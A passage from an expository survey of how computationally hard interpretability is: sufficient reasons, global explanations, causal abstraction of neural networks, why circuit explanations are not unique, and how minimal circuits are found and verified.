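Strict sufficient reasons can be very long, because a single completion that changes the decision rules out a shorter reason, even if billions of others don't change it. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore studied sets that fix the decision with probability at least δ when the other features take random values. For a vaccinated patient with a fever and a cough, fixing only the fever leaves four completions, three of which lead to a flag, so {x₁} is sufficient for δ = 0.75 but not for δ = 0.9.

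This relaxation makes reasons shorter, but in the worst case it doesn't make them easier to find. For δ of at least one half and below 1, Wäldchen and colleagues proved that deciding whether a set of at most k features reaches the threshold is NP^PP-complete. PP is the class of problems that amount to deciding whether more than half of all possible assignments satisfy a condition, however narrow the majority. NP^PP contains the problems that an NP algorithm could solve if it could get the answer to any PP problem in one step. Here the algorithm would choose a set of features and use PP answers to check whether its probability reaches the threshold.

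The PP part comes mostly from requiring exact probabilities. If either answer is acceptable for sets that fall just short of δ, the algorithm can estimate the probability by sampling. With a tolerance of 0.05, 879 random completions give the right answer at least two times in three, and repeating the test makes errors as rare as we like.

Choosing the set remains hard even with this tolerance. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, where d is the number of features and α is any constant above zero. For 10,000 features and α = 0.1, that factor is about 4,000. Returning all the features already guarantees a factor of d, so a polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee little better than that. For sufficient circuits, the known theorems don't rule out a fast method that always comes within a factor of two of the smallest.

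The proof turns a logical formula into a decision on an all-ones input. It replaces each variable of the formula with the AND of many copies. Fixing all copies of a variable at 1 makes their AND 1, while leaving them random makes it almost certainly 0. Choosing which copies to fix therefore amounts to choosing an assignment for the formula. The function also outputs 1 whenever all of a huge group of extra inputs are 1. If the formula has a solution, fixing the right copies makes the output almost certainly 1, so those copies form a short reason for the decision. If it has no solution, the output is 1 only when all the extra inputs are 1, so any reason must include nearly all of them. An algorithm that could reliably tell whether a short reason exists or every reason is enormous would therefore solve satisfiability.

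Adding a feature to a probabilistic reason can also make the decision less likely. For the vaccinated patient with a fever and a cough, five of the eight possible records lead to a flag, so the empty set has a probability of 0.625. Fixing the vaccination entry lowers this to 0.25, because a vaccinated person needs both symptoms. A method that removes features one at a time can therefore stop at a set where no single feature can be removed but two could be removed together. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) reports that Arenas and colleagues proved in 2022 that finding a probabilistic reason that contains no smaller one is NP-hard even for decision trees.

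Experiments have gone better than these theorems might suggest. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) describes a method that efficiently found precise reasons for large decision trees, with around seven features for most of the decisions tested. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) applied the idea to binarized networks, whose weights take only two values, trained to tell pairs of handwritten digits apart. For 0 versus 8, strict reasons averaged 28.8 features, and reasons that held with a probability of at least 0.99 averaged 10.1. But computing the shorter ones took almost 700 times as long, and some runs hit the time limit. Both methods can stop at a set from which no single feature can be removed, which avoids the search that Arenas and colleagues proved hard.

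Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, found an algorithm that has a guarantee and works for any model, because it only needs to run the model on inputs of its choice. The algorithm follows one path through a decision tree that imitates the model, without building the tree. A tree of depth 30 can have a billion leaves, but each path tests at most 30 features. At each step, the algorithm picks the feature that does most to make the output stable under random changes, fixes it at its value in the input, and repeats with the remaining features. At the end, it samples completions to check that the fixed features determine the output with high probability.

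This doesn't contradict the hardness theorem, because Blanc and colleagues ask for less. Their algorithm may fail on a small share of inputs. The size of the reasons it returns depends on the average size of the smallest strict reasons across all inputs, so for a particular input it may return a much larger set than necessary. The guarantee is strong when that average is small, because the size of the reasons doesn't grow with the number of features.

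The main weakness is the assumption that features are binary and all inputs are equally likely. Almost all possible images are noise, so an algorithm could succeed on 99 per cent of them and still fail on every photograph. The probability attached to a reason has the same problem, because it averages over random completions that may look nothing like real patients.

### Which inputs matter across all decisions

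Doctors who want to learn from a network may care less about one patient than about which entries the network ever uses. A global sufficient reason is a set of features that determines the output on every input. For the flagging network, the set must contain all three entries, because each can change the decision for some patient.

A global reason, a set of features that determines all of a model's decisions, can be easier to find than a reason for a single decision. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) proved this in *Local vs. Global Interpretability* for neural networks, where the problem drops from Σ₂ᵖ-complete to coNP-complete, and for decision diagrams, where it drops from NP-complete to polynomial time. For circuits, the global problem is harder. A single decision on n features can have on the order of 2ⁿ/√n smallest reasons, but a model has only one minimal global reason.

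The proof combines two inputs into a third. Suppose S and T are both global sufficient reasons, and two inputs agree on the features S and T share. A third input has the first one's values on S and the second one's values everywhere else. It agrees with the first input on S and with the second on T, so all three have the same output. The shared features alone are therefore sufficient. It follows that removing features in any order leads to the same minimal set, which consists of exactly those features that can change the output for some input. An algorithm only has to test each feature once, though each test is still coNP-hard for a network.

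For perceptrons, the local problem can be solved in polynomial time, but the global problem is coNP-complete. For example, a perceptron might give its four binary inputs weights of 14, 10, 6 and 1, and output 1 when the total is at least 17. The fourth input matters only if the others can add up to exactly 16, which 10 and 6 do. If the threshold were 19, the fourth input would never matter, because the others cannot add up to 18. With many large weights, deciding whether an input matters is again the subset sum problem.

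The splicing argument works only if the third input can occur. If fever and cough always occur together, either entry can stand in for the other, and an auditor again has to choose between them. Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, studied when an input can be removed from a fixed system, described by a compact circuit, without changing any of its decisions. When every combination of inputs is possible, checking whether one input can be removed is coNP-complete. When some combinations never occur, deciding whether k inputs are enough is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Many combinations never occur in medical records or images, so restricting the question to realistic inputs can make it harder in the worst case.

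The restriction can also change the answer. Simas trained a decision tree with 121 leaves to recognise handwritten digits from sixteen image blocks, each with four possible brightness levels. On the 510 distinct images held out from training, eleven blocks are enough to reproduce all the tree's decisions. On all 4¹⁶ possible inputs, about four billion, fifteen are needed. Simas could establish this without running the tree on every input, by comparing the pairs of leaves with different predictions, at most 7,260 in all. Each of the four extra blocks is needed because some pair of inputs differs only in that block and gets different predictions.

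Some of these inputs don't look like plausible handwriting, so fifteen may be more than anyone needs in practice. But eleven is known to be enough only for the 510 images, much as a circuit found on a test set is known to be faithful only on that set.

A strict global reason often contains nearly every feature, which makes it uninformative. *Unifying Formal Explanations* relaxes the requirement by using an average, which is how often two random inputs that agree on the chosen features lead to the same decision. In the flagging network, this is 53 per cent with no features fixed and 81 per cent with vaccination fixed. Fixing an extra feature can make the decision on one patient less predictable, as it did above, but Bassan and colleagues proved that it never lowers the average over all patients. Therefore, once no single feature can be removed, no larger group can be removed either, so removing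 features one at a time ends at a minimal set. If the average is taken over a fixed dataset, this takes polynomial time for any model that is fast to run, including neural networks. For a single decision, the corresponding problem remains NP-hard.

Bassan and colleagues call these explanations global, but with a fixed dataset they cover only a finite list of inputs. The dataset can also make a set of features look more sufficient than it is. If no two patients in a hospital's records have the same age, weight and blood pressure, each record matches only itself on those three features. The features then count as perfectly sufficient, even if the network never uses any of them.

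Even a correct list of the inputs a decision depends on can leave out most of what a network has learned. Suppose a network outputs 1 when an even number of its 50 inputs are 1. The only sufficient reason for any decision is the full list of 50 inputs. A reader can't infer the rule from this list, even though the rule can be stated in one sentence.

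## How hard is it to find the algorithm a network implements?

A network that computes whether an even number of its 50 inputs are 1 could work in several ways. It could go through the inputs in order and keep track of whether the count so far is even, or it could compare the inputs in pairs, then compare the results in pairs, and so on. Both algorithms give the same output on every input, so we can't determine which one the network uses from its outputs alone. We have to look inside for the intermediate results that each algorithm would produce.

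Causal abstraction is a formal account of what counts as finding the algorithm a network implements. An algorithm here is a list of variables, each of which depends on earlier ones, and a map τ translates the network's internal states into values of these variables. Each allowed intervention i on the network corresponds to a change ω(i) to the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if τ(N(x, i)) = A(x, ω(i)) for every input x and every allowed i, where N and A run the network and the algorithm. In the simplest version, each variable has its own block of neurons, and some neurons may belong to no variable. Specifying the blocks matters because, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, agreement under interventions doesn't by itself determine where in the network a variable sits.

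### A network that adds three numbers

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea with a network that outputs x + y + z. One hypothesis is that the network adds x and y first, then adds z, and that some group of neurons, L, holds x + y. To test this, we run the network on (4, 5, 6) and record the activations of L. We then run it on (1, 2, 3) and overwrite L with the recorded activations. The same change to the algorithm replaces 1 + 2 with 4 + 5, so it returns 9 + 3 = 12. If the network also outputs 12, the hypothesis has passed one test.

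This test alone doesn't show that L holds x + y. If L held y + z, the swap would replace 2 + 3 with 5 + 6, and the output would still be 1 + 11 = 12. Recording the activations on (4, 5, 7) instead distinguishes the two possibilities, because the output is then 12 if L holds x + y and 13 if it holds y + z. If x, y and z are whole numbers from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs of inputs, so a computer can try every swap.

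Real networks rarely pass every test. Geiger and colleagues trained two language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared them with an algorithm that first works out the relation between matching phrases. To measure partial success, they took 1,000 examples and linked two examples if swaps in both directions came out as the algorithm predicted. They then looked for the largest group in which every pair was linked. This is the Clique problem again, but they could still solve it for graphs of this size. The groups were much larger for a BERT-based model, which got 88 per cent of the test questions right, than for an older type of network, which got 46 per cent.

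### Checking a match and searching for one

The difficulty depends on what we already have. If we have a proposed algorithm and map, we only need to check them. If we have only an algorithm, we need to find a map, and if we have neither, we need to find both.

Checking a proposed algorithm against a network on a finite list of inputs is quick as long as each test swaps only a few variables at once. Checking it on every possible input is coNP-hard, because this includes the problem of deciding whether two logic circuits always agree. The definition of abstraction in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) requires the algorithm and the network to have the same outputs. We can therefore take any two logic circuits, build one as a network, and propose the other as the algorithm, with no intermediate variables. The proposal is correct exactly when the circuits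 agree on every input.

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, prove upper bounds on the complexity of a related problem. They allow an algorithm to differ from the system it describes and measure the gap by the largest discrepancy over all inputs and allowed interventions. They then ask whether rewriting the algorithm's equations, while keeping its variables, can close the gap. Given the map from the system to the algorithm, this problem is in NP, where instance size is the number of interventions multiplied by the number of possible inputs. The version that changes the system's equations instead can be solved in polynomial time in the same instance size if each of the algorithm's variables has its own block of system variables.

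This measure of size makes the bounds weak for neural networks. A network with 50 yes/no inputs has about 10¹⁵ possible input combinations, so an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in that number can still be far too slow. The theorems also take the map as given and don't show that any version of the problem is hard.

Finding the map requires searching over ways to assign neurons to variables. With 100 neurons and two intermediate variables, each neuron can belong to either variable or to neither, which gives 3¹⁰⁰ possible maps. Geiger and colleagues considered it intractable to test every location and searched only those suggested by the structure of the sentences. Deciding whether any map gives an exact match on all inputs is in Σ₂ᵖ, because the question has the form "there is a map such that for all inputs …". The problem is also coNP-hard, because when the algorithm has no intermediate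 variables, all that remains is to check for an exact match on all inputs.

If we have neither the algorithm nor the map, the problem is trivial unless we limit the algorithm's size, because the network is itself an algorithm for its own behaviour. If we allow at most k steps, the problem of deciding whether a suitable algorithm exists is again in Σ₂ᵖ. There may be no such algorithm, though some researchers conjecture that surprising behaviour always has a short explanation.

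| Task | Finite list of inputs | Every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| Check a given algorithm and map | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Find a map for a given algorithm | in NP | coNP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
| Find a map and an algorithm of at most k steps | in NP | coNP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |

These entries follow from the definitions if the map has a short description and is quick to compute in both directions. "In NP" is only an upper bound on difficulty, so those searches could turn out to be easy. No published theorem seems to establish how hard it is to find a map for a neural network. The results of Adolfi and colleagues on patching come closest, but they don't apply directly because a map may use any number of neurons.

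In practice, researchers use distributed alignment search, which looks for a map by gradient descent, the method used to train networks. It usually rotates the space of a layer's activations and swaps some of the new coordinates. Each coordinate can mix many neurons, so a variable doesn't need its own neurons. The definition of abstraction doesn't require the map to be a rotation, but more flexible maps cause a different problem.

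### When any algorithm fits

Suppose a network's three hidden neurons copy x, y and z, and its output neuron adds them. A different algorithm first computes p = xy and then returns x + y + z + p − xy. It always gives the right sum, because p and xy cancel. If we take p from the input (4, 5, 6), where it is 20, and insert it into a run on (1, 2, 3), where xy is 2, the algorithm returns 6 + 20 − 2 = 24.

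The network never multiplies anything, but it can pass this test if the map is unrestricted. The hidden state contains the whole input, so the map can do all the multiplication itself and label each state with the right value of p. After the swap, the map can translate the new label back into a hidden state with the required sum, such as (24, 0, 0), and the network adds these numbers and outputs 24.

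Sutter and colleagues proved that this works very generally. Their theorem covers any network and any algorithm that meet five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable.
- No layer loses information about the input.
- Every layer has states that lead to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that it is easy to find. For networks that meet the other conditions, asking whether a map exists amounts to asking whether the network and the algorithm give the same outputs. That can still be coNP-hard to determine, but we learn nothing about the network's insides from the answer.

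The experiments show that training can find such maps, even for networks that haven't learned the task. One task was to decide whether two pairs of vectors are alike, meaning that the vectors match in both pairs or in neither. The algorithm tests each pair separately and then compares the results. In a small network with random weights, swaps made with the most flexible maps produced the output that the algorithm predicted over 80 per cent of the time.

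Sutter and colleagues also tested language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to name the recipient in sentences where one of two people gives something to the other. The algorithm's only intermediate variable recorded the order in which the names appeared. Flexible maps matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size, although only the models with at least 160 million parameters learned the task when trained.

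The match was poor when the test sentences contained names that weren't in the map's training data. The map had apparently memorised the names instead of finding a variable that the model uses. Testing a map on new kinds of input can therefore expose some empty matches, even if the map passes on new sentences with familiar names.

### Restricting the map

A linear map can't make the adding network appear to multiply. Under a linear map, a swap can only shift the network's sum by fixed multiples of the differences between the two inputs' entries, and no choice of multiples reproduces the change in xy on every input. Restricting the map makes a match more informative because the map can no longer carry out the algorithm, so the match depends more on how the network stores and uses information. In the largest language model, linear maps came close to a perfect match only after the model had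 learned the task, while the most flexible maps did so throughout training.

Some networks seem to store information in non-linear ways, and a search limited to linear maps can miss variables that those networks use. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how flexible a map should be.

Linear maps can also produce false matches. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model with an extra neuron that records whether a sentence's subject is a man or a woman but doesn't affect anything else in the model. A separate direction in activation space controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can mix the two into a single coordinate at 45 degrees to both. Say the extra neuron is −1 for a man and +1 for a woman, and the verb direction is −0.5 in both cases, where anything below zero means singular. Swapping the mixed coordinate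 from a sentence about a woman into one about a man adds half the neuron's difference of 2 to the verb direction, raising it to +0.5. The verb becomes plural, so the model appears to make verbs agree with gender.

A similar false match can look like a plausible discovery. To add 27 and 64, a person carries a one from the units to the tens, and researchers had suggested that language models might do the same. In Llama 3.1 8B, a search using rotations found no variable that matched the carry, but a search using slightly more flexible linear maps did. When researchers removed the two dimensions that the map had found, the model's accuracy on two-digit additions fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't need those dimensions to add, though not conclusive, since models can sometimes compensate for missing parts. Researchers who find a match should therefore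 check whether the network depends on what they found.

### Several explanations that all pass

Even a search that can examine every candidate may not single out one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another checks separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is.

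Méloux and colleagues studied a network small enough to enumerate all its circuits, and found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. These circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, or about 536 each on average, where an interpretation is a way of assigning logic gates to a circuit's neurons. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for parts of the network that could implement each one. They found 159 mappings that passed every swap test, including some for each algorithm.

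As the hidden layers widened from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. These are undercounts, because the search skipped the denser circuits. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because it left fewer spare neurons, but the effect levelled off after four gates.

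Several explanations fit these networks, and even choosing the simplest didn't narrow them to one. This limit is neither computational nor adversarial, because more computing time would only have made the list longer, and nobody had hidden anything in the networks.

Whether an explanation needs to be unique depends on what it is for. Méloux and colleagues point out that people who only want to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. Someone extracting knowledge from the network may not need one either, because every correct algorithm for XOR states the same fact about the inputs and the output. Uniqueness matters more for a claim about how the network reaches its answer, since several incompatible claims can pass the same tests.

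Larger models also have alternatives, though it is less clear how much they differ. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested every subset of 12 selected neurons in language models with one to two billion parameters, using two-step questions such as one that leads from *The Lion King* through Simba to Scar. Patching all 12 neurons usually changed the final answer to the intermediate one. Among the questions where it did, two subsets with no neurons in common could each produce the same change in 3 of 10 for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for a third. Such alternatives were more common when the model was less sure of its answer. These subsets aren't complete rival explanations, because changing an answer is easier than reproducing the model's behaviour.

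Some different-looking circuits may be versions of the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used words of different frequencies to extract 75 circuits for a copying task from five language models. The circuits had different connections but worked about equally well on one another's words. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99 per cent of their performance. By contrast, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven of the choices analysts have to make and reports that its circuits were not functionally interchangeable. Researchers therefore can't tell from the wiring alone whether two circuits are rival explanations.

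Adolfi and colleagues note that this redundancy makes a circuit easier to find but harder to justify as the explanation. If one in a million candidates is sufficient, a random search needs about a million tries on average, compared with about a thousand if a thousand in a million are sufficient. But in the second case, the circuit it finds is only one of a thousand that would have passed the same test.

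## Which easier versions of the problem can be solved?

If size doesn't matter, finding a sufficient circuit is trivial, because the whole network is one. Finding the smallest is NP-hard. Between these extremes there are weaker kinds of minimality, and some of them are quick to reach. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four degrees and illustrate them with a small network. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, and six parts:

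- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂
- v₆ = x₂ XOR x₂, which is always 0

The output is the XOR of all six parts, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Since v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅ and v₆ adds nothing, the output always equals x₂. A circuit counts as faithful here if it outputs x₂ on all four inputs while the parts outside it are off.

| Degree | What a faithful circuit must satisfy | Example |
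|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing at least one known part breaks it | all six parts |
| Locally minimal | removing any single part breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | removing any group of parts breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Minimum | no faithful circuit has fewer parts | v₁ |

Each example meets its own degree of minimality but not the next. The whole network breaks without v₁, but removing v₆ has no effect. In the second circuit, removing any single component changes the output, but removing v₂ and v₃ together doesn't. The third circuit computes x₁ XOR (x₁ XOR x₂), which equals x₂. Neither of its parts is enough alone, but v₁ computes the same output by itself. Hadad and colleagues give v₁ to v₅ as their example of a quasi-minimal circuit, but it is also locally minimal, since removing any one of the five changes the output.

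### Removing parts one at a time

Finding a quasi-minimal circuit takes very few tests. Adolfi and colleagues list the network's parts and use binary search to choose how many to remove from the start of the list. Removing none leaves the network faithful, and removing all of them breaks it. The search first removes half the parts and tests the rest. If the rest is faithful, the search removes more, and if not, it removes fewer. Each test halves the gap between a number of removals that is harmless and a larger number that breaks the network. When the two numbers differ by one, the smaller number of removals leaves a faithful circuit that would break if the next part on the list were removed. A network with a million neurons needs about 20 tests, and for a single input each test is one run of the circuit.

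The result depends heavily on the order of the list. If the list for the XOR network runs from v₆ down to v₁, the search returns v₁, v₂ and v₃ after two tests. If it runs from v₁ up to v₆, the search returns the whole network, because v₁ is the breaking point. Adolfi and colleagues suggest using the network's weights and gradients to choose a better order.

Greedy removal instead tests the parts one at a time. ACDC, an automated greedy method that Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, works from the output back towards the input and deletes each component whose removal barely changes the behaviour. Adolfi and colleagues argue that such a fast algorithm is unlikely to solve the hard versions of the problem but is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. This would explain why ACDC produces interesting circuits that often contain superfluous parts and vary with its settings.

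More tests don't always lead to a smaller circuit. On the XOR network, greedy removal from v₆ down to v₁ makes six tests but deletes only v₆, leaving five parts. The binary search on the same list leaves three parts after two tests.

Greedy removal may keep a part that later deletions make removable. Repeating the passes until one deletes nothing gives a locally minimal circuit, and takes up to about n²/2 tests for n parts, or 500,500 for a thousand. But locally minimal circuits can still be much larger than necessary. Hadad and colleagues describe a network that takes a number x between 0 and 1 and adds up x and any number of cancelling pairs, each of which adds relu(x) and subtracts it again. Removing just one member of a pair changes the output from x to 0 or 2x. With 500 pairs, greedy removal keeps all 1,002 parts regardless of the order in which it tries them, although two are enough.

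### When adding parts never does harm

When parts can cancel each other, adding one to a faithful circuit can make the circuit unfaithful. In the XOR network, v₁ is faithful alone, but v₁ and v₂ together are not. A test for faithfulness is monotonic if every circuit containing a faithful circuit is also faithful.

With a monotonic test, one greedy search pass finds a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose the search ended with a circuit that contained a smaller faithful one, and let c be a part that only the larger circuit has. When the search tested c, the remaining parts still included the whole smaller circuit. Because the test is monotonic, they would have passed without c, so the search would have deleted c. Adolfi and colleagues leave open whether a fast algorithm can always find subset-minimal circuits when the test isn't monotonic.

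Hadad and colleagues found a kind of test that is monotonic under two conditions. The test lets the removed parts take any values they could have on inputs from a chosen region, instead of setting them to zero, and the circuit must give nearly the same output as the network for all of these values. The first condition is that the region includes every input on which the circuit has to be faithful. The second is that any value one part can take in the region and any value another part can take there must occur together on some input in the region. Putting a part back then cannot make a passing circuit fail, because the part computes a value for which the circuit already passed the test.

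The first condition is easy to arrange, but real networks will rarely meet the second exactly. For example, if two neurons both copy x₁, no input makes one of them 0 and the other 1. A test could let each removed part vary independently over its own range, which would guarantee monotonicity. But the circuit would then have to work for combinations of values that never occur, and would probably need more parts.

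### Proving that no smaller circuit exists

A subset-minimal circuit may not be the smallest. The network built earlier from the triangle ABC and a fourth point D has ten neurons, and on input 1 it outputs 1 if at least three of its four line neurons are on. The test is monotonic for this input because none of the weights is negative. If greedy removal starts by deleting the line from A to B, it has to keep the other three lines and all four points, so it ends with nine neurons, one more than the minimum.

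Hadad and colleagues get from one to the other with blocking sets, which are sets of parts whose removal breaks the whole network. When the test is monotonic, every faithful circuit must contain at least one part of every blocking set. Otherwise, removing the blocking set would leave the circuit intact, and the remaining network would still be faithful. So the smallest set that contains at least one part of every blocking set, called a minimum hitting set, is a minimum circuit. If we know only some of the blocking sets, the size of the smallest hitting set for those is a lower bound on the size of the minimum circuit.

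On the triangle network, the method works as follows:

1. Remove each neuron alone. The network breaks without the input neuron, the output neuron, A, B or C. Every faithful circuit therefore needs at least these five, but they aren't faithful by themselves.
2. Remove each pair of the other five neurons. The network breaks without any two lines, and also without D and one of the triangle's lines. The smallest set that touches all these pairs consists of the triangle's three lines.
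3. Test the eight neurons together. They are faithful, so no faithful circuit is smaller.

This takes 20 removals and two tests of candidate circuits, whereas there are 1,024 subsets of the ten neurons.

Finding a minimum hitting set is itself NP-hard, but existing solvers often do it quickly. The number of removals is a bigger obstacle. A network with 34 neurons has 6,579 groups of up to three neurons that could be removed, and one with 10,000 neurons has more than 166 billion.

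The bound also fails if the test isn't monotonic. Removing any one of v₁ to v₅ breaks the XOR network, so the method would return these five parts as a minimum circuit, although v₁ alone is enough.

### Checking a circuit on a whole region of inputs

A circuit can be checked on a finite list of inputs by running it on each one. For a continuous region, such as all images within a small distance of a photograph, Hadad and colleagues use verification tools, which prove that no input in the region violates a stated property, find one that does, or run out of time.

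Most leading tools calculate bounds on each neuron's value. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) shows how these bounds can be too loose. In its example, the inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, one neuron computes x₁ + x₂, and another computes x₁ − x₂. Each neuron's value lies between −2 and 2, so simple interval arithmetic puts their sum between −4 and 4. But the sum is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. More precise methods express the bounds in terms of the original inputs, so that x₂ cancels.

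If the bounds are still too loose, the tool splits the problem into cases. For example, it treats inputs that turn a ReLU neuron on separately from inputs that leave it off, and calculates tighter bounds for each case. At worst, the number of cases doubles with every neuron, which is how the NP-hardness of verification shows up in practice.

Verification tools normally check one network at a time, so Hadad and colleagues join the full network to a copy reduced to the circuit. They feed both the same input and ask whether their outputs can differ by more than a set tolerance. To also vary the values of the removed parts, they add another copy of the network that runs on a different input and supplies those values.

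They ran greedy removal on networks for four datasets: CIFAR-10 (small photographs), MNIST (handwritten digits), GTSRB (German traffic signs) and TaxiNet (runway images for steering a taxiing aircraft). One version tested each removal only on sampled images, and the other used the tool α,β-CROWN to certify each removal for the region around those images. Each circuit covered three images. The removable parts were neurons for MNIST and filters for the other datasets, where a filter is a small pattern detector that the network slides across the image. They set removed parts to zero.

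| Dataset | Parts in network | Sampled: parts kept | Sampled: robust | Sampled: time | Certified: parts kept | Certified: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 34 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 6.8 | 180 s |

"Robust" is the share of circuits that stayed within the tolerance throughout the region. The certified circuits were all robust by construction. On average they had at most about three more parts, but on CIFAR-10 they took about 13,000 times as long to find.

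The low figures for sampled circuits depend partly on a strict definition of failure. A CIFAR-10 circuit failed if changing each pixel value by at most 0.015 could make its score for the correct class differ from the network's by more than 2, even if the predicted class stayed the same. When MNIST circuits only had to preserve half of the winning class's lead over the runner-up, 73 per cent of the sampled ones were robust.

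Larger regions also require larger circuits. When MNIST pixels could change by 0.05 instead of 0.01, none of the sampled circuits was robust. The guarantee still held for the certified circuits, but they kept 28.8 of the 34 neurons on average, so they explain little.

Similarly, when the removed filters on CIFAR-10 could take a range of values instead of zero, the certified circuits kept an average of 65.6 of the 72 filters and took about 90 minutes each to find. On MNIST, by contrast, circuits certified this way had 17 neurons, compared with 20 when removed neurons were set to zero.

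In another experiment on MNIST, each circuit covered one image and had to withstand changes to both the input and the removed neurons. Binary search was the fastest method but left larger circuits than greedy removal. The hitting-set method was the slowest, even with 14 parallel processes and groups of at most three neurons. In some runs, greedy removal produced a circuit exactly as small as the lower bound, and some of the hitting sets were faithful circuits. No circuit was smaller than its lower bound, which is consistent with the test being monotonic but doesn't prove it. So researchers can sometimes find a minimum circuit in a very small network and show that it is one.

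### What solvers for NP-complete problems offer

Because the local problem is NP-complete, researchers can translate it into satisfiability or integer programming and use existing solvers. Integer programming means finding whole numbers that satisfy linear constraints and minimise some quantity. The triangle network needs one variable per neuron, which is 1 if the circuit keeps the neuron and 0 otherwise. A line neuron only works if the circuit keeps the points at both ends, so AB ≤ A and AB ≤ B, and likewise for the other lines. The line variables must add up to at least 3, and the solver minimises the number of neurons kept. General ReLU networks need more variables to record which neurons are on.

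Adolfi and colleagues point out that this route is available for sufficient circuits, ablation, clamping and patching on given inputs, though they propose it only as an untested possibility. It is worth trying because such solvers handle many large instances. For large models, however, even writing the problem down could be difficult, since the program has to encode every weight that affects the answer.

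For global sufficient circuits, no such direct translation exists unless Σ₂ᵖ equals NP. Researchers could still alternate between two solvers. The first finds a small circuit that is correct on all the inputs collected so far, and the second searches for an input on which that circuit fails. If the second solver finds one, it adds that input to the collection and the first solver runs again. If it proves that none exists, the circuit is globally faithful. Existing solvers are built for the problem in each step, but the number of rounds can grow exponentially.

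### How far verification scales

The newest broad evidence comes from an annual competition, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 per cent. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

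These figures describe only a particular set of problems, not networks in general. α,β-CROWN solved only 38 of a set of 60 image-classifier problems that the organisers selected to cover a range of difficulty. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, but some of the questions about it allow only one pixel to change. The vision transformer benchmark uses two models with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and two or three layers. Even a small language model with 100 million parameters is over a thousand times as large. Checking a circuit is also harder than checking a network's robustness, because the tool has to compare at least two copies of the network.

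Memory is another limit. The weights of a layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons take about 4 gigabytes, and calculating the bounds requires more large tables. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the weights across two graphics processors, which cut peak memory use by 34 to 39 per cent on wide networks without loosening the bounds. They also obtained a complete proof for one of the competition's CIFAR-100 networks. Adding processors eases the memory limit but doesn't stop the number of cases from doubling.

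Text poses another difficulty because it has no obvious equivalent of a small region around an image. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) instead considers all texts up to a certain length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens, and a verifier that can only run the model may have to try all of them. A tool that reads the weights can in principle do better, but the paper concludes that practical verification needs structured sets of texts, such as texts that follow a fixed grammar.

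### What the easier versions leave out

An investigator who wants to steer a model loses little by accepting a set of neurons that may not be the smallest possible. Adolfi and colleagues give a fast algorithm for quasi-minimal patching, which finds a set of neurons that produces the desired output when patched, and identifies one neuron that can't be removed from the set without losing that output. The set may contain superfluous neurons, but the intervention still works on the inputs tested.

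Removing the breaking point of a quasi-minimal circuit breaks that circuit, but it may not switch off the behaviour, because the full network may have a backup. In the triangle network, the eight-neuron circuit fails without the line from A to B, but the full network still has three working lines and outputs 1. Investigators can check for backups if they have a short list of suspect neurons. Adolfi and colleagues proved that checking robustness to removals is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of suspect neurons. With 20 suspect neurons, there are about a million combinations to try removing, regardless of the size of the rest of the network.

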